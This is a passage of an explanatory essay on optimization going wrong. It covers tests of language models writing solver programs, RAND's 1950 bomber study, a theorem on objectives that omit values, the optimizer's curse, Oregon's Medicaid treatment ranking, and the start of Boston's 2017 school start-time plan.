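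In *Right Answers, Costly Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 561 problems to eleven general-purpose models. The most accurate, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 91.3% right, and the least accurate got 37.1%. Of the 6,171 programs, 4,602 ended with the solver reporting an optimal solution, and 338 of those, about one in fourteen, had the wrong objective value. A program can also be wrong even when its objective value is right, but this seems to be rare. A manual review of 359 correct answers in *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) found four such cases.

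The gap can be far wider on harder problems. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) cites a test on problems that combined several requirements. In that test, 91.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs gave the solver something it could solve, but only 0.5% were correct.

A program can also leave out a requirement that the description states. If the diet program left out the nutritional requirements, the cheapest diet would be no food at all. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, point out that comparing a model's code with its written mathematics may not reveal the omission, because both can leave out the same requirement. They tested six sizes of model on 3,034 problems and found that the mathematics matched the code in only 43.2% of outputs. Their repair method raised this to 88.2%, but only 40.2% of outputs then both matched and were correct.

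Models also have trouble getting the numbers from raw data. *NLData2Opt* (Liu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) had them pick out the relevant columns of a table, calculate missing coefficients or predict future values from past ones. The best average score was 0.77 out of 1, with partial credit for near misses. The models tested included Claude Opus 4.6, so newer ones may do better.

*OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most realistic test so far, with 31 tasks from paid industrial projects. Eleven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, could question a simulated client about the business. Depending on the model, between 45% and 88% of the plans met all of the client's constraints. Those plans reached 97% to 101% of the quality of the human experts' plans, so the models optimized well once they had the constraints right. Coding errors were the largest category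 of errors for only two of the eleven models. For Grok 4.6, which had the highest share of acceptable plans, 69% of the errors concerned the objective or the handling of uncertainty.

Asking a model to check its own work leaves many errors unfixed. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SemOPT*, found that three rounds of self-correction fixed 66.7% of the programs that failed to run or had no solution, but only 21.4% of those that ran and solved the wrong problem. Programs that run give the model an answer that looks fine, with no error message to work from.

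*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) produces error messages for the second case by changing the numbers and solving again. If a larger budget makes the plan worse, or if a plan still costs money when every requirement is zero, the program must be wrong. The tests raised no false alarms and caught 56.1% of the main kinds of formulation error. They can miss a single coefficient that is wrong by a constant factor, because the plan still responds to changes in the right direction. They also check the program only against the written description. Dantzig's requirements set no limit on salt, so a program that prescribed 200 bouillon cubes would have passed.

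Someone has to ask about a limit like that. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the models asked the client between 87% and 98% of their questions before writing any solver code. Dantzig called his doctor about the salt only after tasting what the second run prescribed. Late questions were rare in the study but often useful. When one model, Hy4 Preview, had a complete plan that had not yet passed its own checks, 71% of its questions led to a confirmed fix. No model got above 37% with its opening questions. Part of that difference is expected, because a late question is usually about a problem that has already shown up.

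## RAND's 1950 bomber study: a value left out of the objective

In March 1950 the RAND Corporation finished a study that used optimization to plan an atomic strike on the Soviet Union. The problem was much larger than Dantzig's diet experiment at RAND, and nobody could try out the plan as he could try out a diet. The US Air Force had commissioned the study but rejected its advice. The usual explanation, that RAND's objective gave no weight to the lives of the bomber crews, is only partly right.

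### What the study maximized

The mathematician Edwin Paxson led the study. He hoped to put warfare on a rigorous mathematical footing, and the work kept growing until RAND's president pressed him for a usable result in 1949. Watts (2017), in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, gives the problem as Paxson then defined it:

maximize the damage done by the first strike

subject to a fixed sum of money to buy, operate and maintain the force for four years

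and a fixed amount of fissile material for the bombs

The team compared at least 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers. The winner was a turboprop (a plane whose turbine engines drive propellers) that would fly without refuelling. It was cheap, had a long range and performed just well enough to reach its targets. The plan was to send enough of these planes to overwhelm the Soviet air defences. Many would be decoys without atomic bombs, and RAND expected heavy losses.

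The decoys follow from the two constraints. Once the fissile material ran out, more money could buy planes but no more bombs, and a plane without a bomb adds damage only by drawing fire away from a plane that has one. The objective did not count unspent money or surviving crews, so any decoy that added any damage was worth sending. Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, reports that the RAND economist Jack Hirshleifer criticized the fissile constraint almost immediately. He argued that the Air Force could buy more fissile material given time, so a long-range plan should have had only the money constraint.

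The team's model of air combat may have made decoys look even better. It gave a Soviet interceptor in a good position a 60% chance of shooting down a bomber, whereas the figure from the Second World War was about 2%.

### Did the study ignore the crews?

Banzhaf writes that RAND gave the crews' lives zero weight because they seemed impossible to quantify. The published version of his paper, which Conversable Economist's *The Origins of the Value of a Statistical Life Concept* (2014) quotes, repeats the claim about zero weight. But a footnote in the 2013 version mentions an alternative model that minimized lives lost per unit of damage. Watts, citing RAND's own summary of the study, lists three criteria and the bomber that each one selected:

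| Criterion | Bomber selected |
|---|---|
| Damage for a fixed cost, whatever the losses | Turboprop of about 107,000 lb |
| Damage per pound of aircraft lost | Turboprop of about 107,000 lb |
| Damage per aircrew lost | Turboprop of about 170,000 lb |

Paxson left the crews out of the main objective but counted them elsewhere in the study. Counting them made the best bomber about 60% heavier, though it was still a turboprop. The extra weight may come from counting crews instead of people. Each plane has one crew, so a bigger plane can do more damage for each crew at risk, and a plane gets no credit for carrying three people instead of ten.

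The omission therefore explains the plan's high casualties better than it explains the choice of propellers. The three criteria are not conclusive, because a jet could have come second on both cost and crews and still been the best compromise. But other assumptions favoured turboprops. According to Banzhaf, the study allowed only one strike and restricted the bombers to North American bases, although the Air Force planned to refuel at bases much closer to the Soviet Union.

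The assumption of a single strike also removed an indirect reason to protect the crews. If the bombers had to fly again, losing a trained crew would reduce the damage done in later strikes, so even an objective that counted only damage would give some value to bringing crews home. With one strike, that objective gave no value to a crew's survival after it had dropped its bombs.

### The Air Force's response

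Many Air Force leaders were former pilots, and Banzhaf describes them as furious. In June 1950, General George Kenney of the Air University, the Air Force's school for officers, complained to the chief of staff about the "budget" bombers. His staff argued in a detailed critique that jets would be more efficient with a larger budget, and probably also if surviving bombers could fly more missions.

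The budget assumption soon failed. North Korea invaded the South that month, and the Defense Department's budget for the next fiscal year exceeded $47 billion. President Truman had proposed limiting defense spending to $14.3 billion for the year then ending. Hirshleifer thought the study's budget was large, and the Air University thought it was small. Both could be right, since the budget could be large relative to the supply of bombs but small relative to the price of jets.

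The Air Force had already ordered 87 B-47 jet bombers in 1948 and settled on an all-jet design for the B-52. Watts thinks the B-52's long service largely vindicates the officers who rejected RAND's advice. That service is good evidence that jets were worth buying, but it does not show that RAND would have chosen them if its objective had included crews.

The Air Force kept the method, partly because such studies looked scientific and helped it compete with the Navy for money. RAND quickly produced a follow-up under Paxson's assistant Edward Quade. The follow-up compared only types of bomber, adopted the Air Force's own attack plan and allowed several strikes.

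### The criterion problem

The *criterion problem* was RAND economists' name for the difficulty of choosing the measure by which an analysis ranks its options. Six of them, including Hirshleifer and Charles Hitch, the head of the economics division, wrote a paper about it in January 1951. According to Watts, they argued that maximizing the ratio of one physical output to one physical input will normally select a wasteful system. Damage per pound of aircraft lost, for example, leaves out money and crews, so a solver would use any amount of either to save a pound of aircraft.

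*Sub-optimization* means finding the best option for one part of a larger problem. Analysts can't avoid it, because nobody can optimize a country's whole defence at once. McKean (1957) warns in *Criteria of efficiency in government expenditures* that people working on different parts may apply inconsistent criteria. Hitch (1953) complains in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* that analysts usually adopted the first plausible criterion that came to mind, or tried several and compromised among the results.

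His best example comes from a reply to the mathematician Bernard Koopman. Koopman (1956), in *Fallacies in Operations Research*, had discussed a screen of warships that protects merchant ships from submarines, and had measured its quality partly by the chance of keeping the submarines out. Hitch (1956), in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, points out that keeping every ship in harbour maximizes this chance. If a constraint rules that out, the next answer is probably to pack the warships into a few very dense screens, which may leave too few screens to get enough supplies across the Atlantic. The screens are there to get supplies across, so the measure used for each screen conflicts with the aim of the whole operation.

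Hitch concludes that analysts should beware of criteria that need one constraint after another to prevent absurd results. Dantzig's diet, which needed caps on bouillon cubes and bran, is a good example.

Koopman and Hitch agreed that the most common fallacies in the field concern the choice of what to count as merit and what to count as effort. Hitch's reply takes up several of Koopman's:

- *Authorititis* is letting the customer choose the criterion.
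- *Mechanitis* is using a computer as a substitute for hard thinking. The analyst writes down every criterion that occurs to him and optimizes for each in turn. Hitch adds that some analysts then take a majority vote, as if all criteria were equally good.
- Koopman also blamed some of the worst errors on measuring effort in money. Hitch guessed that analysts erred even more often by failing to use money where it was the best measure available.

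Hitch does not mention the bomber study here, but the study had optimized for three criteria in turn, and a majority vote across those criteria would have chosen the lighter turboprop by two to one.

In *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (1960), Hitch and Roland McKean write that the best system is in principle the one with the largest excess of gains over costs. In military problems, however, there is usually no accepted way to subtract dollars or lost aircraft from destroyed targets. Watts lists four errors that they describe. He connects the first and third to the bomber study, and the others fit it too:

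| Error | Example from the bomber study |
|---|---|
| Overlooking the absolute size of a gain or cost | A small strike that loses one crew can have a better ratio than a large strike that loses ten |
| Setting the wrong size of gain or cost | The budget was too small for jets to compete |
| Neglecting effects outside the problem | Choosing turboprops would have set back the Air Force's use of jets |
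| Using the wrong concept of gain or cost | The main criterion counted dollars and fissile material but not lives |

McKean illustrated the first error in 1964 with two bombing systems. One is already on hand, destroys 10 targets and costs $1 billion. The other destroys 200 targets and costs $50 billion. The first system destroys 10 targets per billion dollars and the second destroys 4, so the ratio favours the cheaper system even though it might lose a war.

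The Air Force should fix either the budget or the number of targets before comparing the systems, because it has only one copy of the first. The ratio would be a fair test if the Air Force could buy twenty copies, which would destroy 200 targets for $20 billion. Paxson's main criterion fixed the budget, but his other two divided damage by losses, which the budget did not fix.

### A theorem about omitted values

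Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about objectives that leave something out. They describe the state of the world by L numbers, called attributes, each measuring something a person cares about. Their main assumptions are:

- The state's true worth to the person, U, rises whenever any attribute rises.
- All attributes compete for limited resources. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises whenever any attribute rises.
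- Each attribute i has a minimum, bᵢ.
- The program maximizes an objective that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of them.

The first theorem is that if the program settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Suppose an omitted attribute were above its minimum. The program could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts toward the score. The new state would be possible and would score higher, so the program would not have settled on the old one.

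Suppose a town divides 10 units of money between x and y, and the true worth of a division is √x + √y. The best division is 5 and 5, which is worth 4.47. If the objective counts only x, the solver gives x all 10 units, which is worth 3.16.

Testing the objective on small changes might not reveal the problem. If the town starts with 1 unit for x and 9 for y, the true worth is 4. As the solver moves money to x, the true worth rises for the first four units, reaching 4.47 at the even split. It then falls back to 4 when x has 9 units and y has 1, and ends at 3.16 when x has all 10.

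Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that driving an attribute to its minimum need not be bad. If the true worth were x + 0.5y, giving y nothing would be correct. Their second theorem gives conditions under which the damage can be arbitrarily large. It requires that, for any level of worth u, the possible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, a world changed far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any incomplete objective and any u, however low, if some omitted attribute can fall far enough, the program eventually pushes the true worth down to u or below.

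The proof extends the first one. Among the possible states worth at least u, one has the highest score on the incomplete objective. Taking a little more from the omitted attribute and giving it to one the objective includes raises the score further. So the program can reach its maximum score only by leaving the states worth at least u. The converse also holds. If the condition fails, a program can maximize at least one incomplete objective without the true worth staying below a certain level.

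The size of the loss depends on how far the omitted values can fall. In the town, y cannot fall below zero, so the loss stops at 29%. The paper's example is a website that divides its users' attention among ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The true worth is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective counts only revenue and engagement, the highest-scoring state has 7.07 of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. The loss is again 29%, which is serious but far from unlimited.

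### Testing the remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose holding the omitted attributes constant, having people update the objective regularly, or doing both. RAND's economists discussed putting a price on the omitted value and showing officials the trade-offs. Adding a constraint is another option. The table applies several of these options to the town's 10 units. Where the starting point matters, x starts with 9 units and y with 1.

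| Remedy | x | y | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: maximize x | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| Maximize x + 0.5y | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| Hold y at its starting level | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| Maximize √x + 0.5√y | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| Require at least 3 units for y | 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| Update the objective after each unit moves | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |

Holding omitted attributes constant prevents further harm but preserves a bad starting point. It is also difficult, because the program must avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed for it.

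**Updating the objective** works in the town if the objective always counts whichever of x and y would benefit more from another unit. Starting from 9 and 1, the objective counts y until the two are equal, and then someone stops the program. But the program must not move too quickly. If people could check only after every 5 units, the division would jump from 9 and 1 to 4 and 6, and then back again.

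The guarantee also depends on the strong assumption that the program never wastes resources. Without that assumption, the program could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain elsewhere, and the only safe choice would be to switch the program off immediately. Combining updates with holding omitted attributes constant leads to the best possible state, under further assumptions about the shapes of U and C, but the program must be able to do both.

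RAND came close to regular updating in an air base study that Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues finished in 1954. According to Watts, the team briefed the Air Force about 92 times as its results developed. The Air Force had asked where to put overseas bases, but the team ended up studying how to protect the bombers from a Soviet attack. Watts considers this one of RAND's best studies.

Hirshleifer proposed putting a price on the omitted value. If replacing a man costs $10,000 in training but the Air Force would rather lose $15,000 of equipment than lose him, the model should base the cost of his loss on the most the Air Force would give up to avoid it. The 1951 paper agreed that some such exchange rate must exist but said that predicting it would be very uncertain.

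In his 1963 dissertation, Jack Carlson, a former Air Force pilot, tried to infer the dollar value of a life from past decisions. Banzhaf reports that the rules for when pilots should eject implied a value of at least $270,000. The decision to build an escape capsule for the B-58 bomber implied a minimum between $1.17 million and $9 million. These are lower bounds, so they can all be correct, but they give a planner very little guidance on the actual value.

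Even a poor estimate of a value's weight may be much better than zero. In the town example, giving √y half its proper weight loses only 5% of the best possible worth, but this depends on the objective having diminishing returns. With the linear formula x + 0.5y, the solver still allocates nothing to y, just as the city budget went entirely to the programme with the slightly higher score. Similarly, a linear objective that gave too little weight to each lost crew could have left RAND's plan unchanged.

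In 1960, Hitch and McKean preferred to show the trade-offs because they knew of no generally valid price for a life. An analyst would find the cheapest way to do the job at each level of casualties, and officials would choose. The 1951 paper, which Hitch co-wrote, had been less favorable to this approach. It pointed out that any choice from such a list implies a price for lives, which the designers could have used from the start had they known it.

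As in the tax simulation, this remedy covers only the values someone has included. A third use for the town's money would get nothing in any efficient combination of x and y.

**A constraint** works like Dantzig's caps. The solver goes to the limit and stops, so it gives y only the 3 units required. To set a limit on crew losses, the generals would have had to say how many were acceptable.

### When an omission does no harm

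Maximizing the objective gives no reason to sacrifice an omitted value that does not compete with anything in the objective. Suppose x and y have separate budgets of 10 units each. Taking money from y would not raise the score, but neither would spending y's budget well, so someone else has to make sure that it is well spent.

Leaving a value out of the objective can also be harmless when that value rises along with one that is included. This was largely true of the crew's interests on the way to the target, because a bomber that the Soviets shot down before it got there did no damage. But the crew's interests competed with the objective once the bombs were dropped, since fuel for the return flight took up weight and money that could have gone into the attack.

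## Oregon's 1990 ranking of treatments: when errors in the scores set the order

Oregon assigned numerical values to death, pain, disability and almost every other effect of illness, and used them to rank medical treatments. The state's Health Services Commission released the ranking in May 1990 and soon abandoned it, partly because some dental work ranked above surgery for appendicitis.

The ranking was for Medicaid, the programme through which the federal government and the states pay for poor people's health care. A 1989 law extended Oregon's Medicaid to all legal residents below the federal poverty level. To afford this, the state planned to cover fewer treatments rather than fewer people. The commission would rank every treatment, the legislature would draw a line where the money ran out, and Medicaid would not pay for treatments below it.

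### From a telephone survey to a ranking

The commission ranked *condition-treatment pairs*, such as appendicitis with removal of the appendix. Terdal (2024), in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, reproduces a detailed account of the method, written in 1992 by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of the US Congress. Doctors and other practitioners drew up about 1,600 pairs, and the commission ranked them by this formula, with the lowest result first:

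cost per unit of benefit = C / (NB × D)

C is the cost of treating a patient, NB is the net benefit on a scale from 0 to 1, and D is the number of years the benefit lasts. One unit of benefit is a year of healthy life, often called a quality-adjusted life year.

The net benefit combined two kinds of judgement. Clinicians estimated how patients would be doing after five years, with and without the treatment. In a telephone survey, 1,001 Oregonians rated 6 limitations and 23 symptoms on a scale from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 (good health). OTA gives surgery for chronic middle-ear infection as an example:

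| State after five years | Value | Without surgery | With surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect health | 1 | 50% | 91% |
| Ear pain or trouble hearing | 0.783 | 10% | 3% |
| Trouble thinking clearly, limited recreation | 0.571 | 25% | 5% |
| Death | 0 | 15% | 1% |
| Average value | | 0.721 | 0.962 |

The net benefit is the difference between the averages, 0.241. The surgery costs $1,500 and the benefit lasts 69 years, so a unit of benefit costs about $90.

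### Why a sorted list is enough

Write nⱼ for the number of patients with pair j, cⱼ for the cost per patient, bⱼ for the benefit per patient and xⱼ for the fraction of these patients whose treatment Medicaid pays for. With a budget of B, the problem is:

maximize Σⱼ nⱼ · bⱼ · xⱼ

subject to Σⱼ nⱼ · cⱼ · xⱼ ≤ B

with every xⱼ between 0 and 1

This linear program can be solved without a solver. The best plan funds treatments in order of cost per unit of benefit, lowest first, until the money runs out. If a plan paid for a treatment at $200 per unit while some patients went without one at $100 per unit, moving money from the first treatment to the second would raise the total benefit. Hadorn's *Oregon priority setting process* quotes the health researchers Weinstein and Stason, who state the same rule. The number of patients cancels out of the ratio, so it affects where the funding cutoff falls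 but not the order of the list.

The argument assumes that paying for one pair does not change the benefit of another, which is false when two pairs involve the same condition. Suppose a drug costs $100 and brings 8 units of benefit, and an operation costs $1,000 and brings 10. The operation costs $100 per unit. But for a patient who could have the drug instead, it adds 2 units for $900, or $450 per unit. Oregon's formula would give the $100 figure, because it compared each treatment only with no treatment.

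### Teeth and appendixes

David Hadorn, a physician, published the most notorious rankings in his 1991 article *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon*. The last column here follows from the others:

| Treatment | Rank | Net benefit | Years | Cost | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth capping | 371 | 0.08 | 4 | $38.10 | $119 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | 372 | 0.71 | 48 | $4,015 | $118 |
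| Splints for a jaw-joint disorder | 376 | 0.16 | 5 | $98.51 | $123 |
| Appendectomy | 377 | 0.97 | 48 | $5,744 | $123 |

An ectopic pregnancy grows outside the womb and can kill the woman. (Rounding probably explains why its surgery looks slightly cheaper per unit than tooth capping but ranks below it.)

The 1990 list would probably not have denied anyone an appendectomy. The legislature later funded 83% of a revised list, and the same share of the 1990 list's 1,600 pairs would put the funding cutoff near rank 1,325. But people who see absurd rankings among treatments they can judge have little reason to trust the rankings near the cutoff, which they can't judge.

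DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the Oregon plan, write in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that the 1990 list conflicted with the judgement of every commissioner. In their example, treatment for crooked teeth caused by thumb-sucking ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions because it was cheap and effective.

One explanation is bad data. *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared the list with Oregon's own cost-effectiveness data and with published economic studies, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation with Oregon's data was 0.99, so the commission had applied its formula faithfully. The correlation with the published studies was -0.08. Published studies have errors too, but this lack of agreement suggests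 that many of Oregon's numbers were poor.

The ear example includes an estimate that 15% of untreated patients will be dead in five years, which is hard to believe. If the patients counted as dead in both groups were instead in perfect health, the net benefit would fall to 0.101 and the cost per unit would rise from $90 to $215. The surgery would drop from well above appendectomy in the ranking to well below it.

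The survey also introduced errors. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, an appendix to the OTA evaluation, shows that losing consciousness from seizures or coma took only 0.114 off a person's score, while stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea took off 0.370. Respondents rated stomach trouble by itself, but they rated coma only as part of a description of someone who was also confined to bed, in hospital and unable to eat without help. To isolate the effect of coma, the commission used the difference between that rating and the rating for the same description without coma. Coma made little difference to a state that was already so bad, and the formula applied that small difference to everyone. A similar subtraction made having to stay in a hospital or nursing home score slightly better than wearing glasses. In addition, 38% of respondents gave some inconsistent answers, such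 as rating a health problem above the best possible health.

Broad categories also made the scores less accurate. The Office of Technology Assessment found that one condition-treatment pair on the later list covered both a simple sore throat and gangrene of the tonsils. An average score describes neither patient well, and Medicaid has to pay to treat both or neither.

Hadorn argued that the problem was more fundamental, because cost-effectiveness conflicts with the *rule of rescue*, people's sense that they have a duty to save an identifiable person whose life is in danger. David Eddy, another physician, replied in *Oregon's Methods* (1991) that much of the failure came from faults in how Oregon had applied cost-effectiveness analysis.

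The numbers give some support to both. Even with a perfect net benefit of 1, appendectomy would cost $119.67 per unit, slightly more than tooth capping at $119.06. So the clinicians had not undervalued appendectomy on this scale. They may well have overvalued tooth capping, since a true net benefit of 0.04, half the score it received, would double its cost per unit and move it far down the list.

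But correcting that number would only change how many capped teeth the formula counts as equal to one surgery for ectopic pregnancy. The surgery costs as much as capping 105 teeth, and the formula rates the two as about equally good. If capping a tooth had a net benefit of 0.04, it would take about 213 teeth to match the surgery. Someone who thinks that no number of teeth outweighs a life will object to both figures and want a ranking more like the 2020 airport method, in which no number of lesser items can outweigh a higher one.

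### The optimizer's curse

Errors in scores do more harm when people sort by the scores. Suppose ten treatments are equally good, and each score is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each score is unbiased, but the highest of the ten exceeds the true value by 1.54 on average, because the top treatment is the one with the largest positive error.

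James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. In their example, which *Optimizer's curse* quotes, the excess is 0.85 with three options. With a hundred options it is about 2.5, so the curse matters even more when AI training searches a huge number of outputs for those that a reward model rates highly.

The proof works for any unbiased scores. Call the option with the highest score the winner, and compare it with the option that is truly best:

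1. The winner's score is at least as high as the best option's score, or it would not have won.
2. The best option's score equals its true value on average, because the scores are unbiased.
3. The best option's true value is at least as high as the winner's.

On average, the winner's score is at least as high as its true value, and it is higher if errors sometimes put the wrong option on top. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, fixed some of their simulation results but confirmed that the average overestimate shrinks as the true values get further apart. Errors then change the winner less often.

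The curse is also milder for a long list with a low cutoff. If 709 treatments were equally good and a state funded the 587 with the highest scores, those scores would be only about 0.3 too high on average.

The usual correction is to shrink each score towards what one would have expected before seeing it. Suppose true values vary around an average of m with a standard deviation of τ, and a score's error has a standard deviation of σ. If both are normally distributed, the best estimate of the true value is:

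m + (τ² / (τ² + σ²)) · (score - m)

The noisier the score, the closer the estimate moves to the average. If the assumptions are right, each estimate is correct on average given all the scores, so the option with the highest estimate does not, on average, turn out worse than estimated. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, points out that a paper its author published a year after Smith and Winkler's also used this kind of Bayesian analysis.

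When all the errors are equally large, shrinking lowers the winner's score but leaves the order unchanged. Oregon's errors were not equally large. Suppose every net benefit has an error with a standard deviation of 0.04. That is half of the figure for tooth capping but only 4% of the figure for appendectomy. Suppose also that treatments bring 5 units of benefit per $1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. These assumptions are invented, but they show how shrinking can change the order:

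| Treatment | Units per $1,000 | Standard deviation of error | After shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth capping | 8.40 | 4.20 | 6.15 |
| Appendectomy | 8.11 | 0.33 | 8.07 |

Appendectomy now ranks clearly higher. But if the average treatment brought 10 units per $1,000 instead of 5, tooth capping would rank higher, with 9.46 to appendectomy's 8.13. The commission could have estimated the average and the spread from its 1,600 ratios, although those estimates would have been only as good as the ratios.

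Shrinking also assumes that the errors are independent, and many of Oregon's were not. The weight for coma lowered the scores of every treatment that prevents seizures or blackouts. A correction that treats each error as separate cannot distinguish this shared error from a real difference between those treatments and others.

Shrinking the scores doesn't help either if they measure the wrong thing. Someone who believes in a duty to rescue would still reject Oregon's list even if the state had measured every cost and net benefit perfectly.

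### Seventeen categories and many exceptions

For its next list, the commission merged the pairs into 709 and sorted them into 17 categories, which it ranked by importance. Treatments that prevent death from an acute illness and lead to full recovery came first, maternity care came second, and treatments with little or no effect on quality of life came last. Within each category, the commission ordered the pairs by net benefit, without dividing by cost. Then the commissioners went through the list line by line and moved pairs by hand.

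To rank the categories, the commissioners scored each one, discussed the results and revised their scores. The scores were meant to reflect values that residents had expressed at public hearings and 47 community meetings, but about two-thirds of the people at the community meetings worked in health care.

The commission's staff thought the final review had moved about a quarter of the pairs. OTA compared the list before and after the review and found that 53% of the pairs had moved by at least 25 lines and 24% by at least 100. A pair's final rank correlated at 0.85 with its category but only 0.47 with its net benefit.

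The 1991 list, which relied heavily on the commissioners' judgement, barely reflected the original formula. Tengs and colleagues found that the correlation between the list and Oregon's own cost-effectiveness data fell from 0.99 in 1990 to 0.06 in 1991. The correlation with published economic studies rose from -0.08 to 0.39, so the 1991 list agreed better with those studies than the 1990 list, which was supposed to measure cost-effectiveness.

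Some of the commissioners' manual moves were clearly sensible. Hepatorenal syndrome, kidney failure caused by liver disease, started at line 166 because the commission had classed it as a fatal illness in which treatment could prevent death. Many clinicians considered it untreatable at the time, and the commissioners moved it down to line 606. They also moved Lyme disease up from line 607 to line 387.

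Other moves took cost into account again, but without a formula. Of the 25 most expensive pairs, 15 moved down the list by at least 100 lines. The 1990 method had stated exactly how much cost counted, so people could dispute that weight. After the review, nobody could tell from the list how much benefit would have justified a given cost.

Like Dantzig's caps, an override fixes only the errors someone notices. It is most useful when the person making it knows something the formula leaves out and records it, so that others can check it and improve the formula. When overrides move a quarter of the lines by a hundred places or more, the formula's ranking is little more than a first draft.

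In 1991 the legislature funded lines 1 to 587. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the first treatment it left out was surgery for slipped disks.

### The federal refusal

Oregon needed federal permission to spend federal Medicaid money this way. In August 1992, Louis Sullivan, the US Secretary of Health and Human Services, rejected the plan. In the papers that Terdal reproduces, Sullivan's department objected that the list was based in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than another person's, and that this would violate the Americans with Disabilities Act.

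The department's main evidence was the telephone survey. People without a disability tend to rate life with it lower than people who have it, and the commission had found the same pattern in its data. Oregon's lawyers argued that the survey had little influence on the final list. But the state's own analysis showed that replacing the survey's values with a constant would move more than 120 treatments by at least 30 places, and one by 161.

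The survey weights illustrate the objection. Respondents took 0.373 off for having to use a walker or a wheelchair. If a treatment saves someone's life but leaves him in a wheelchair, each year he lives counts as 0.627, compared with 1 for someone who recovers fully. An earlier Californian survey, which calculated its weights differently, took off only 0.060, so the same year would count as 0.94. Better measurement could therefore remove most of the gap, but any weight above zero leaves some of it.

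The department also objected to particular lines on the list. Oregon would have paid for liver transplants for people with cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, unless alcohol had caused it. OTA noted that transplants had similar success rates in both groups.

According to DiPrete and Coffman, federal officials would let the ranking consider only whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs. The commission denied that its method was biased but removed the survey data. The federal government approved the plan on March 19, 1993, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritized List Overview*.

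This restricted what could go into the formula but not the decisions that resulted. DiPrete and Coffman write that the commissioners' subjective judgement then became more important, and that many of the public's values entered the list that way. If those values included a bias against disabled people, that bias could have entered too, and it would have been harder to find than a weight of 0.373.

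### A formula with fewer overrides

The commission adopted a new formula in 2006, and Oregon has used it since 2008. The Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013) gives it as:

score = category weight × total impact × effectiveness × need for service

Treatments now fall into nine categories, with weights from 100 for maternity and newborn care down to 1 for care that makes little difference. The impact score adds points for healthy life, suffering, effects on other people, vulnerable groups and, in two categories, preventing complications. Treatment for schizophrenia scores 75 × 16 × 3 × 1 = 3,600, and treatment for minor sprains scores 5 × 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 2. Cost affects the order only when treatments have the same score.

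The commissioners overrode this formula for fewer than 5% of lines, compared with over 70% under the previous method. The new formula matches their judgement much better, but this is weaker evidence that the order is right, because the commission also chose the weights and the scores.

The "need for service" factor looks like a mistake. It is the share of diagnosed patients who need medical services. If only one patient in ten needs a treatment, the treatment's score falls by 90%, even if it saves that patient's life. In the 1990 formula, the number of patients cancelled out because fewer patients meant both less benefit and less cost. The new formula leaves out cost, so nothing cancels the reduction.

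The list has also saved less money than its designers hoped. DiPrete and Coffman reported in 2007 that the funded lines cost about 90% as much as the whole list would, partly because much of the expensive care ranks high. When revenue fell, the federal government was reluctant to let Oregon cut more lines, so the state cut eligibility and payments to providers instead, which the list was meant to prevent.

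The legislature currently funds lines 1 to 470, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritized List of Health Services*. The funding line has not moved since 2012, and no other state uses such a list, according to the agency's *Benefit Update*. The federal government is ending the arrangement on January 1, 2027. From that date, Oregon may no longer refuse to pay for a treatment because it ranks below the funding line (Oregon Health Authority, 2026). The state will instead decide by medical necessity, with criteria guided by the same commission that now maintains the list.

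## Boston's 2017 school start times: an optimal plan the city rejected

Oregon's commissioners could move one treatment up the list by hand without reordering the rest. School start times are harder to adjust this way because one bus may serve several schools in a morning, and changing one school's start time can leave another without a bus. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used optimization to choose start times for all 125 of Boston's public schools at once. The plan did well on the goals the district had set, but the district withdrew it after about two weeks of protest.

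### Joining bus routes to start times

*From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes the method. Boston's timetable dated from 1990, when the city divided its schools into groups starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. The groups were supposed to rotate start times every five years but never did. By 2017, 74% of high school students started before 8:00, although medical research links early starts to poor health and weaker school results in teenagers. Elementary schools tended to start later in wealthier neighbourhoods.

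The main decision variable, a(S,t), equals 1 if school S starts at time t and 0 otherwise. A constraint gives each school exactly one time. The plan used start times every 15 minutes from 7:15 to 9:30, according to the Dorchester Reporter (2017). That makes ten choices for each school and 10¹²⁵ possible timetables.

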